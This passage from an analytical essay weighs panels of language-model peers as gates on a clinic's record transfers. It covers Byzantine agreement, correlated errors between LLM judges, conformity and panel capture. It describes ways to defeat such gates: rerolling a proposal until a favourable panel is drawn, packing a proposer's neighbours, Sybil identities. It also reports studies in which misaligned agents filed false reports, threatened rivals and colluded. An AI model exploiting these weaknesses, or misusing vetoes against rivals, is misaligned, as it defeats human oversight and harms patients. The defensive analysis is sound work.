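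However, Q must give every honest node the same answer. He and Yu point out that classical consensus assumes such strict, deterministic rules. A language model's judgment doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose each of the clinic's four peers accepts a certain ambiguous consent form 80% of the time, independently on each reading. All four accept it only 41% of the time, and a peer that reads it twice contradicts itself 32% of the time. The protocol's proofs don't cover what happens if an honest peer proposes a transfer it considers valid and the others reject it, or if it has to carry out a verdict that its own check would now reject.

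Running the same model with fixed settings may not remove the variation. Xu and Ounis ran the same text encoder in two computing environments, and the outputs agreed only to within about four parts in ten million. This difference hardly affects the meaning, but a cryptographic hash changes completely when any digit changes. Two honest nodes could therefore compute different hashes from the same text and fail to certify a verdict they agreed on.

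The usual solution is to consult each model once and have it sign its vote. Q then checks only the votes, much as He and Yu's quorum predicate does, and every node can repeat that check. But a transfer can pass Q because the peers approved it, even though the patients may not have consented. The clinic should therefore put any part of the rule that it can write as code directly into Q, so that no number of mistaken votes can override it.

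### When only neighbours vote

In a hospital group with several hundred agents, most pairs of agents have no direct link, so a message may pass through a liar. Anand and Pappas give the classical condition for agreement in such a network. N must still be at least 3f + 1, and the connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network, must be greater than 2f. With one liar, the connectivity must be at least three, so that any two agents can compare messages from three separate routes, of which the liar can corrupt only one.

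This method requires agents to relay messages across the whole network. LeBlanc, Zhang, Koutsoukos and Sundaram (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, described a rule that uses only messages from neighbours. Each node holds a number, which at the hospital group could be an estimate between 0 and 1 of how risky a proposal is. If a node has at most F faulty neighbours, it repeats these steps:

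1. It collects its neighbours' numbers.
2. Among the numbers above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest numbers below its own.
3. It replaces its own number with an average of itself and the numbers that remain.

Each honest node discards the extreme numbers it receives, so a faulty node can influence the average only with a number within the range of the honest nodes' numbers. The honest nodes' numbers therefore never leave that range.

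The rule can also discard honest opinions. Suppose the hospital group has two sites with ten agents each, and every agent is linked to the nine others at its site and to one agent at the other site. The agents at the first site all estimate the risk at 0.1, and those at the second all estimate it at 0.9. With F = 1, each agent discards the one estimate it receives from the other site, so the two sites never agree, even if every agent is honest.

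This network has a connectivity of ten, so connectivity is the wrong measure for this rule. LeBlanc and colleagues used robustness instead. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition, under which a network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least r neighbours outside that group. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for the honest nodes to converge. The two-site network is only 1-robust, because each agent has one neighbour at the other site. Enough extra links between the sites would make it 3-robust, which is enough to tolerate one lying neighbour per agent.

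The rule was designed for numbers, so a gate has to compare the result with a limit to reach a yes or a no. If every honest agent puts the risk above 0.8, no liar can bring the result below 0.8, and a gate with a limit of 0.5 will refuse the proposal. But if the honest estimates range from 0.2 to 0.9, a liar who reports 0.2 in every round may pull the result below the limit. The guarantee is therefore weakest for borderline proposals, where honest peers disagree most.

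### How an attacker captures a panel

Each of these results assumes a limit on the number of faulty nodes, either in total or next to each agent. A large system may have many compromised agents, and a small panel drawn from it may contain more than its share. If a fraction p of all agents is compromised and the system draws n of them at random, the chance of a compromised majority is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2.

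The table gives this chance for two panel sizes. It also gives the chance that a panel has too many compromised members for Byzantine agreement, meaning two or more out of five, or five or more out of 15.

| Compromised agents | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 | Two or more of 5 | Five or more of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% | 26% | 16% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% | 47% | 48% |
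| 40% | 32% | 21% | 66% | 78% |

When 20% of agents are compromised, enlarging the panel from five members to 15 reduces the chance of a compromised majority from 5.8% to 0.4%. This is good protection if a trusted gate counts the votes. If the panel has to reach Byzantine agreement by itself, 15 members still include too many compromised agents 16% of the time, and reducing this below 0.1% would take roughly a hundred members. Once more than a third of all agents are compromised, larger panels eventually make agreement less likely.

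An attacker who can influence the draw has a much better chance of getting a favourable panel. If the system picks the panel from a hash of the proposal, the billing agent can keep changing a word in its proposal and checking the resulting panel until it gets one that suits it. With a 5.8% chance per attempt, this takes about 17 attempts on average. The system should therefore lock the proposal before drawing the panel, and draw it with a random number that the proposer cannot predict or choose.

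Choosing neighbours is even more effective for an attacker. If agents can choose their neighbours, an attacker with three compromised agents out of 300 can place all three next to the proposer and hold a majority of its five neighbours. Only 1% of the system is compromised, but the assumption of at most F faulty neighbours fails for that proposer.

False identities remove the limit. Security researchers call their use a Sybil attack, a name introduced in John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). If an open network has 100 honest agents, an attacker who registers 25 false ones holds 20% of the identities. An attacker who registers 150 holds 60% and would have a majority on 68% of random five-member panels. A false agent may cost little more than an account and the use of a model. *The Sybil Attack* argues that such attacks are almost always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for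 identities. The clinic can keep a register of its own five agents, but an open network needs a gatekeeper or a cost of entry, such as a deposit.

The number of compromised agents may also grow after the panel is drawn. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can spread malicious intent to others that trust it. The binomial formula assumes that agents are corrupted independently, so it underestimates the risk when an infected message can reach a whole panel. The peers could reduce this risk by voting before they read each other's explanations.

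### What happens when language models try to agree

Besides the studies by Anand and Pappas and by Lee and colleagues, tests of agreement among language models include *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025).

| Study | Models | Group | Task |
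|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 4 to 16 honest agents, or 8 honest agents and 1 to 4 liars | Agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama-3.2-3B | 15 honest agents and a varying number of liars | Agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5 Turbo; two 8B Llama models | 1 stronger and 6 weaker agents | Ten maths and ten safety questions |
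| Lee and colleagues | Several pairs, including GPT-5 with GPT-4o; also GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 or 9 agents, 1 to 3 of them liars | Maths and commonsense questions |
| Jo | Small open models as workers, larger models as evaluators | Up to 9 honest workers and 8 honest evaluators, plus liars | 100 difficult multiple-choice questions |

Small models often fail to agree even when none of them lies. In 600 simulations without liars, Berdoz and colleagues gave groups of agents up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the numbers they had started with. Only 41.6% of the groups succeeded, although no agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. The larger of the two models succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller 15.8%, so current frontier models would probably do better still. Merely warning the larger model that liars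 might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Adding agents that actually lied reduced success further. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on a wrong result. Running out of time is the less dangerous failure for a gate that refuses by default, since a stalled vote leaves the forty files where they are. But it would also delay many harmless proposals.

Ordinary code can solve much of this problem. Anand and Pappas had their program remove the highest and lowest numbers before the agents saw them, a simpler version of the filter that LeBlanc and colleagues used. In classical theory, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven liars. Without the filter, groups often failed with far fewer. In one set of trials with two liars, one group in ten agreed without the filter and all ten agreed with it. However, the liars didn't know about the filter and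 were instructed to push towards the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer liar could keep its numbers within the honest agents' range.

Letting the models negotiate a verdict therefore seems unwise. Each of the clinic's peers could vote once, and a short program could apply the quorum rule. Agreement would then depend on tested code, and the models would only have to judge the proposal.

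Zheng and colleagues report that giving more weight to more confident agents can produce correct group answers even when six of seven agents are Byzantine, whereas the classical limit is two. But their Byzantine agents were weaker models with the same instructions as the strong one. These models made mistakes but didn't try to deceive anyone or falsify their confidence. Zheng and colleagues also chose questions that the stronger model would usually get right and the weaker ones would get wrong. The only version with perfect group scores on both the maths and the safety questions used a classifier that estimated confidence from the models' internal activity. A clinic that rents its models from outside vendors normally cannot inspect that activity.

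The other version of the method asked each agent how confident it was. It did well on maths but badly on the safety questions, which came from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. When every agent could talk to every other, the group answered three of the ten safety questions correctly, compared with eight in an earlier trial where the same models exchanged answers without confidence scores. Ten questions are too few to establish much, but this is the closest any of these experiments came to testing whether agents can judge what is permitted.

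Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a liar falsifies its confidence. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of those that score below its own, and then revises its answer. In a group of seven with one liar and two weak agents, the majority was right on 80% of 100 maths problems, compared with 43% under Zheng and colleagues' confidence weighting. With four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three liars, Self-Anchored Consensus achieved 93.3% on a set of competition problems and confidence weighting achieved 10%.

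A plain vote on the agents' first answers would have beaten the last result. The four honest agents, a majority of the seven, had answered every problem correctly before any discussion, so the vote would have scored 100%. Even the better method of discussion therefore lost some correct answers. That method also requires many model calls, with seven agents needing 91 for six rounds on one question.

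Jo removed discussion and asked separate evaluators to score each answer. The system combined their scores by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores cannot move this point very far. The system chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 questions. Jo estimated that two ways of voting on a single agent's proposal would get 64 and 50 right, but based those figures on assumed rankings and did not run the votes. In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system kept choosing a correct answer until Jo added a seventh dishonest evaluator. It then chose the dishonest worker's answer, although most evaluators were still honest. The evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach a result, compared with a few seconds for He and Yu's panel.

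None of these experiments tested a node that tells different peers different things, the lie that defeats three honest-looking agents. Berdoz and colleagues explicitly ruled it out, and the liars in the other studies behaved even more simply. The tasks also differ from the clinic's. When agents only have to agree on a number, any of the starting numbers will do. A maths problem has one right answer, and an agent that can solve it can usually recognise a peer's wrong answer. In the clinic, peers may have no way to verify whether a patient's note covers her whole file, and a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal. A high score on competition maths is therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would allow the forty files to be released.

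## Whether the peers make the same mistakes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. With the error rates used earlier, where each peer misses 10% of violations and wrongly rejects 10% of permitted actions, a majority vote of five independent peers lets through about 0.9% of violations. Requiring unanimous approval reduces that to 0.001% (0.1⁵), but then only 59% (0.9⁵) of permitted actions are approved.

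This reliability disappears if something fools all the peers at once. Suppose that in 5% of violations the patient has signed an acknowledgement of the clinic's privacy notice, and every peer mistakes it for consent. Each peer still misses 10% of violations overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the others. A majority of five misses only 0.13% of those others, but the total is now

5% + 95% × 0.13% ≈ 5.1%

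| Rule | Violations let through, independent errors | Violations let through, 5% fool everyone | Permitted actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 99.1% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 59% |
| Majority of 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% | more than 99.9% |

(The last column assumes that false rejections remain independent.)

Adding more peers of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 5%. Requiring unanimity doesn't help either, and it would still block work at the clinic. Testing the peers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each misses 10% of violations in both cases.

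### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians summarise this loss as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of peers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging n independent error records divides the variance by n, but correlation between the records reduces that divisor to n_eff. In the privacy-notice example, any two peers miss the same violation 5.3% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.47. The five peers therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.47), or about 1.7, independent votes, and adding more peers with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.47, or about 2.1.

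The effective number of votes does not determine how many violations will pass. For example, two panels of three peers are each tested on 100 violations. In both panels, every peer misses ten violations and every pair of peers has four misses in common, so the peers' misses have a correlation of 0.33 and each panel has 1.8 effective votes.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three peers | 4 | 0 |
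| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 12 |
| Missed by exactly one | 18 | 6 |
| Let through if two must approve | 4 | 12 |
| Let through if all three must approve | 4 | 0 |

Panel A is safer under a majority rule, and Panel B is safer under unanimity. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the judges are wrong together. A clinic choosing a quorum should therefore count how often its peers miss the same violations rather than rely on an average correlation.

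### Shared errors on multiple-choice questions

The largest studies of shared errors use exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, averaged across pairs, and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give about 13% and 33%. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

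On the two leaderboards, models from the same company tended to share more errors. But more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure of similarity. Replacing the clinic's peers with better models would make each peer err less often, but might also make the remaining errors more alike.

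A more recent test is closer to the clinic's work because it concerns law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper gives no chance baseline, which would be at least a third with three wrong options. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If 15 such models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

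These figures are only partly relevant to judging actions. A peer's verdict is a yes or a no, so two peers that are both wrong about a proposal always give the same wrong answer. The important measure is therefore how often they are wrong about the same proposal. The figures of 60% and 87% don't measure this, because they count only questions the models had already failed. The majority score is more relevant, although it was also lowered by weak models, the worst of which got only 58% of the questions right.

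The models also answered from memory, whereas a peer at the clinic can read the consent form. Several of the hardest Colombian questions were about a document the models hadn't been given, and another depended on a ruling too recent for their training data. Better evidence could fix failures like these. Another of the hardest questions had faulty options in its answer key, including one that read "thirty percent (10%)".

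Faulty tests can make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on one benchmark and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same answer and the benchmark marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. So if all the clinic's peers contradict the consent register, someone should check the register as well as the peers.

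### Shared errors when models act as judges

Studies in which models judge other material find similar dependence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

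A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed each of its members. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) includes a test of safety judgements, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compared 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Although three different companies made these models, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote matched the reference labels 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the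 labels, since people also differ about which response is safer.

The most direct evidence on gates comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang assembled 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them labelled as actions a gate should block. Four language models and a program with 174 fixed text-matching rules judged the actions. Two of the models, both from Anthropic, each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same action about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The rule program missed 13.4%, but it and one of those models both missed the same action only 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

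Yang converts each joint miss rate P into the number of independent checks that would produce it, ln P / ln g, where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two judges that each miss 10.5% and jointly miss 5.2% are equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks. When he counted a referral to a human as a miss, every pair of models was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 checks, and every pairing of a model with the rule program to between 1.9 and 2.1. Using a judge from another company, DeepSeek, made no clear difference, since its pairings with the other models also came to about 1.3.

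Some of this dependence probably comes from hard cases rather than from anything the models have in common. If some violations are hard for any reader to spot, even unrelated peers will tend to miss them together and let the actions through. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how he measured it, and concluded that his data could not determine the share.

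Yang's dataset has limits. The same team built the rule program and the three collections of actions, and had tuned or patched the program on two of them. On the third, which covers cloud systems and similar software, the program missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked. On risky code from an unrelated team, the program's errors were only about midway between fully shared and independent. A formal test did not establish independence even on the main data. Nobody in the study tried to write an action that would get past both kinds of check. The actions also mostly posed technical hazards rather than questions such as whether a signature amounts to consent.

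### When the proposer shares the blind spot

The billing agent is usually a language model, like its peers. If it means to follow the rule, it proposes a violation only when it has mistaken the violation for a permitted action, so the peers receive cases that one model has already misjudged. This makes shared errors worse, and tests on prepared violations leave it out.

Suppose the billing agent has the same error pattern as the peers in the privacy-notice example. It misjudges 10% of potential violations, and half of these errors involve the notice that every agent misjudges. About half of the violations it proposes will therefore pass a majority vote, compared with 5.1% of all potential violations. The check would still prevent about half of its honest mistakes from taking effect, but the clinic might have expected it to prevent 95%.

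There is evidence that judges are lenient towards models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and found that each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after they accounted for the marked models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. If the clinic can include only one peer from a different family, that peer should probably differ from the proposer.

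### Influence during the check

Peers that would otherwise err independently can also come to share an error while checking. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 models answer questions alone, then asked again after showing them answers attributed to peers. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

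| What the peers said | Broad knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

The models gave way most often when they couldn't work out the answer themselves. At the clinic, a peer can't work out whether a patient withdrew consent by telephone, though it can work out whether a form's wording covers depression treatment.

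To see what this could do to a vote, suppose the five peers have independent errors but vote in turn and see the earlier votes. As long as every earlier vote has been an approval, a peer that was about to reject switches with the probability that Hussain and Nielbo measured for a single wrong peer. At the broad-knowledge rate, the majority lets through 1.3% of violations instead of 0.9%, and at the factual-recall rate it lets through 3.3%. Nearly all the increase comes from cases in which the first peer to vote makes a mistake. (Correct rejections could spread too, but mainly where the first peer rejects the proposal, and those cases contribute only about 0.3 percentage points to either figure.)

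How the peers are labelled also affects whether a model adopts their mistakes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" had an effect. Labelling the peers as safety-aligned changed the overall rate but did not remove the group effect.

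A correct dissenter did not reliably help in these tests. When one peer from another group gave the right answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, the model followed the majority more often, 21.4% of the time. Hussain and Nielbo, who used no group labels, found that a dissenter reduced conformity. If the result with group labels also holds for real panels, a clinic that buys agents from three vendors and shows each vendor's name beside its vote might weaken the effect of a correct objection.

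Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions that told models to stand firm and called for an immediate answer. Each made models keep more correct answers only by making them reject more correct advice, so the same could happen if the peers were told to stand firm. The strongest published instruction, which asks a model to reflect, raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.9 percentage points on broad-knowledge questions and lowered the share of corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Asking the model to reason step by step improved both shares, but only in subjects where models could reliably derive the answer.

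Both studies used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with scripted peers and questions that had known answers, so the rates may not carry over to frontier models judging proposals. Findings also conflict on the effect of peers' confidence. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) summarises earlier work in which confident peers were more persuasive, but Hussain and Nielbo found that peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty.

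### Which remedy removes which cause

Designers can make a panel more diverse in several ways, and each deals with a different source of shared error.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Different model families | Errors particular to one model or company | Errors common to most language models |
| Different evidence | Errors from one missing or false record | Misreadings of the evidence itself |
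| Secret votes | Peers copying each other's verdicts | Errors that peers would make alone |
| A rule-based checker with a veto | Errors of judgement on points that code can test | Breaches that its rules don't cover, and false records |

The most popular remedy is to use peers from different model families, but the evidence for it is mixed. He and Yu's panel did worse without its diversity requirements, and the product-labelling judges shared fewer errors across families than within them. But Yang found no clear advantage from a second vendor, and the three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study shared more errors than any other group tested.

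Mixing strong and weak models may do more to reduce shared mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on general preferences, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of the three frontier judges from different companies was still more accurate on that dataset, scoring 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On the safety data, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%. A weak peer makes different mistakes from a strong one, but also more of them, so the clinic would have to test whether a particular mixture helps.

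The peers can also lose their diversity even if no one at the clinic changes anything. Yang requested one version of a model and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had answered. The gate should therefore record which model produced each vote.

Giving the peers different evidence addresses a cause of shared mistakes that changing the models cannot fix. Five excellent models will all approve the same forbidden transfer if they read the same out-of-date register. The clinic could let the correspondence agent search the patient's messages while the records agent reads the signed form. The majority might then outvote the only peer that saw the withdrawal, so the peers should share the facts they find, but not their verdicts, before they vote. This would expose more of the patient's file to more agents,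 which is a drawback for a rule about privacy. The approach is also largely untested, since the judges in the studies by Yang and by Hossain and colleagues all worked from the same material.

Secret votes are easy to implement and prevent peers from conforming to each other's verdicts. A trusted gate can withhold every vote until it has all of them. Without such a gate, each peer can first publish a hash of its vote combined with a random number, then reveal the vote and the number once everyone has published a hash. The random number is needed because there are only two possible votes, so anyone could hash both and see which one matched. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for research by several agents, uses a similar delay. An agent working in isolation can post its findings but cannot read the others' until it finishes its own task.

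Hiding votes doesn't make the peers' checks fully independent if every peer reads the billing agent's argument first. *Transect* (2026), a tool for evaluating agents, comes with a warning that a verifier that sees the original answer is not giving a blind assessment, even if it is a different model. The peers could read the proposed action and the consent records, commit to a verdict, and only then read the billing agent's reasons. If a peer then changes its verdict, the gate could send the proposal to a person.

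The evidence is strongest for a rule-based checker with a veto. In the privacy-notice example, a majority of five let through 5.1% of violations. Adding a checker that independently missed 13.4% of violations, as Yang's did overall, would reduce this to 0.7%. If the checker missed 53%, as Yang's did on unfamiliar actions, the rate would fall only to 2.7%. Adding the checker as a sixth voter without a veto would achieve almost nothing, because the five mistaken peers would outvote it.

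The checker's rules should cover what the models miss, and its accuracy is a poor guide to whether they do. Yang added rules for cloud systems that reduced the checker's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. This did not improve any group of three judges, because at least one judge in each group already caught each violation that the new rules caught. The checker also has to use a different method from the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of trained judge.

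The clinic could limit false rejections by counting a model's veto only if code can confirm its grounds. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a similar rule with two small models that reviewed choices among seven policies. When either model could overrule freely, it replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. When it had to identify a breach and a compliant alternative that the task's data confirmed, it replaced none of them and fixed as many breaches as before. At the clinic, a peer might have to name a patient whose register entry shows no consent. But this would exclude the objection that a patient agreed to share only her knee records, which needs a model to raise it. Such objections could count as ordinary votes or go to a person.

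Whichever remedies the clinic chooses, it needs to test the whole panel on violations with known answers, and it will need many cases to detect rare joint failures. If a panel lets through none of n independent test violations, we can be 95% confident only that it lets through less than about 3/n of violations in general. He and Yu's 150 unsafe scenarios could at best have shown a rate below 2%, and Yang's 560 a rate below about 0.5%. To show that fewer than one violation in a thousand gets through, the clinic would need about 3,000 test violations, including enough of the unusual consent forms on which its peers are most likely to agree on a wrong answer.

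## Whether the peers check honestly

A test on 3,000 known violations would measure how often the clinic's peers can recognise a violation, but not what they do when a different verdict would benefit them or when nobody is likely to notice that they didn't look. A peer might reject a competitor's harmless proposals, join others in approving a forbidden one, or approve everything without reading it. A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. For example, a penalty for unjustified rejections gives peers a reason to approve without looking.

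### Rejecting a rival's proposals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied how agents behave when they can accuse each other. They simulated three competitive settings. In the first, agents marketed products on social media and competed for the votes of simulated users. In the second, chatbot services answered the same requests and users picked the better answer. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse. Each setting had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version, every report removed the accused agent for the rest of the 15 rounds.

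Half the agents were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made some by further training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They prompted others to win at all costs, and some versions of this prompt also hinted at misusing reports or explicitly told the agent to do so. A separate model judged which agents had actually broken a rule.

The agents trained on bad data filed many false reports in the social media and chatbot settings, although nothing in their training had mentioned reports. Some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors, and a few threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to file reports. The system removed agents that had never broken a rule nearly as fast as those that had.

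In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt think self-interest explains the difference. When agents compete for users, removing any competitor wins users, but in fishing, the agents that overfish are the ones that damage everyone's catch. Agents prompted to win at all costs, however, filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most agents were gone within three rounds.

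Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways of handling reports. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before removing anyone. Another version also removed the reporter if the check failed, which deterred false reports but punished honest mistakes just as severely. Their preferred methods keep a reliability score for each reporter:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the check confirmed, and f is the number it rejected. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total against the accused, and the system runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a record of false reports needs other agents to report the accused too. A false report lowers the reporter's score but never removes the reporter.

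An agent can exploit this score by mixing true reports with false ones, so the final version makes each false report cost more than the last:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, an agent with five confirmed and five rejected reports scores 0.13, compared with 0.54 under the simpler formula.

The table shows how well each method separated violators from compliant agents. A value of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns of figures are for the agents trained on bad data. The last column gives the worst result across all 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent.

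| What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Remove the accused if a check confirms the report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| The same, but remove the reporter if the check fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

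Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, because those agents kept incriminating themselves. Ye and Steinhardt recommend escalating penalties for a designer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. They acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could attack the model that checks the reports, which their simulations did not cover.

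### What carries over to a veto

All these penalties come after the act, so the study doesn't show that peers can prevent one. It does show that some agents will misuse power over their competitors without being trained or told to, and a veto is such a power. The clinic's agents have little reason to compete at first, but if the clinic renews its three vendors' contracts based on how many tasks their agents complete, each vendor gains when another's proposals fail.

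A veto is less destructive than a report that removes the accused. The proposer loses only one action, and the proposal stays on record, so somebody can examine the same facts again. With a quorum, one hostile peer may not be able to block a proposal alone. If three of four peers must approve, blocking takes two rejections. However, if half of all agents were misaligned, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, and rejected their rivals' proposals whenever they could, a random panel of four would contain at least two misaligned agents 69% of the time.

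The reliability score is harder to transfer, because violations may be rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposals at the clinic break the rule, and an honest peer has the 10% error rate assumed throughout. It rejects nine of the ten violations and 99 of the 990 permitted proposals, so 92% of its rejections are wrong. The simpler formula would lower its score from 0.67 to about 0.10, even though the peer is as accurate as the clinic expected. In the simulations, half the agents were misaligned, so an honest reporter had many real violations to find.

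Escalating penalties would also be a problem in a gate that runs for years, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of mistakes, while credit for correct rejections grows only in proportion to their number. With k = 3, a peer whose rejections are right 90% of the time would have a score of 0.36 after 100 rejections and 0.06 after 1,000. This didn't matter over 15 rounds, but the clinic would have to let old mistakes expire.

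A better measure would be how often a peer wrongly rejects proposals from each agent. If the records agent rejects 10% of permitted proposals overall but 60% of those from one competing vendor's agent, its ordinary errors don't explain the difference. To measure this, someone has to review a sample of rejected proposals. Few systems would include that review by default, since a blocked action causes no visible accident.

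### Cutting off a violator

False accusations are less of a problem when the accuser has to prove them. *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) describes a system in which agents exclude violators without a central authority. Two agents that want to deal with each other must first find a path through the network, and every agent along the path can refuse to help. If one of the two then breaks the rule, the victim can reveal what happened to the agents on the path. They already hold an encrypted copy of the exchange, so they can confirm the victim's account.

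An agent that enforces the rule can avoid dealing with known violators, block them from reaching others through it, stop recommending them as partners, and tell the agents on the path about any violation against it. A violator is completely excluded once all its neighbours block it.

If everyone enforces the rule, the number of violations has an upper limit. In a network of 100 agents with ten neighbours each, ten violators can break the rule 990 times if agents avoid only those that have wronged them, because each violator can wrong each of the other 99 agents once. If the agents use all four methods, each violator can break the rule only once through each neighbour, for a total of 100. Even in this best case, one of the violations before exclusion is complete could be the release of the forty files at the clinic.

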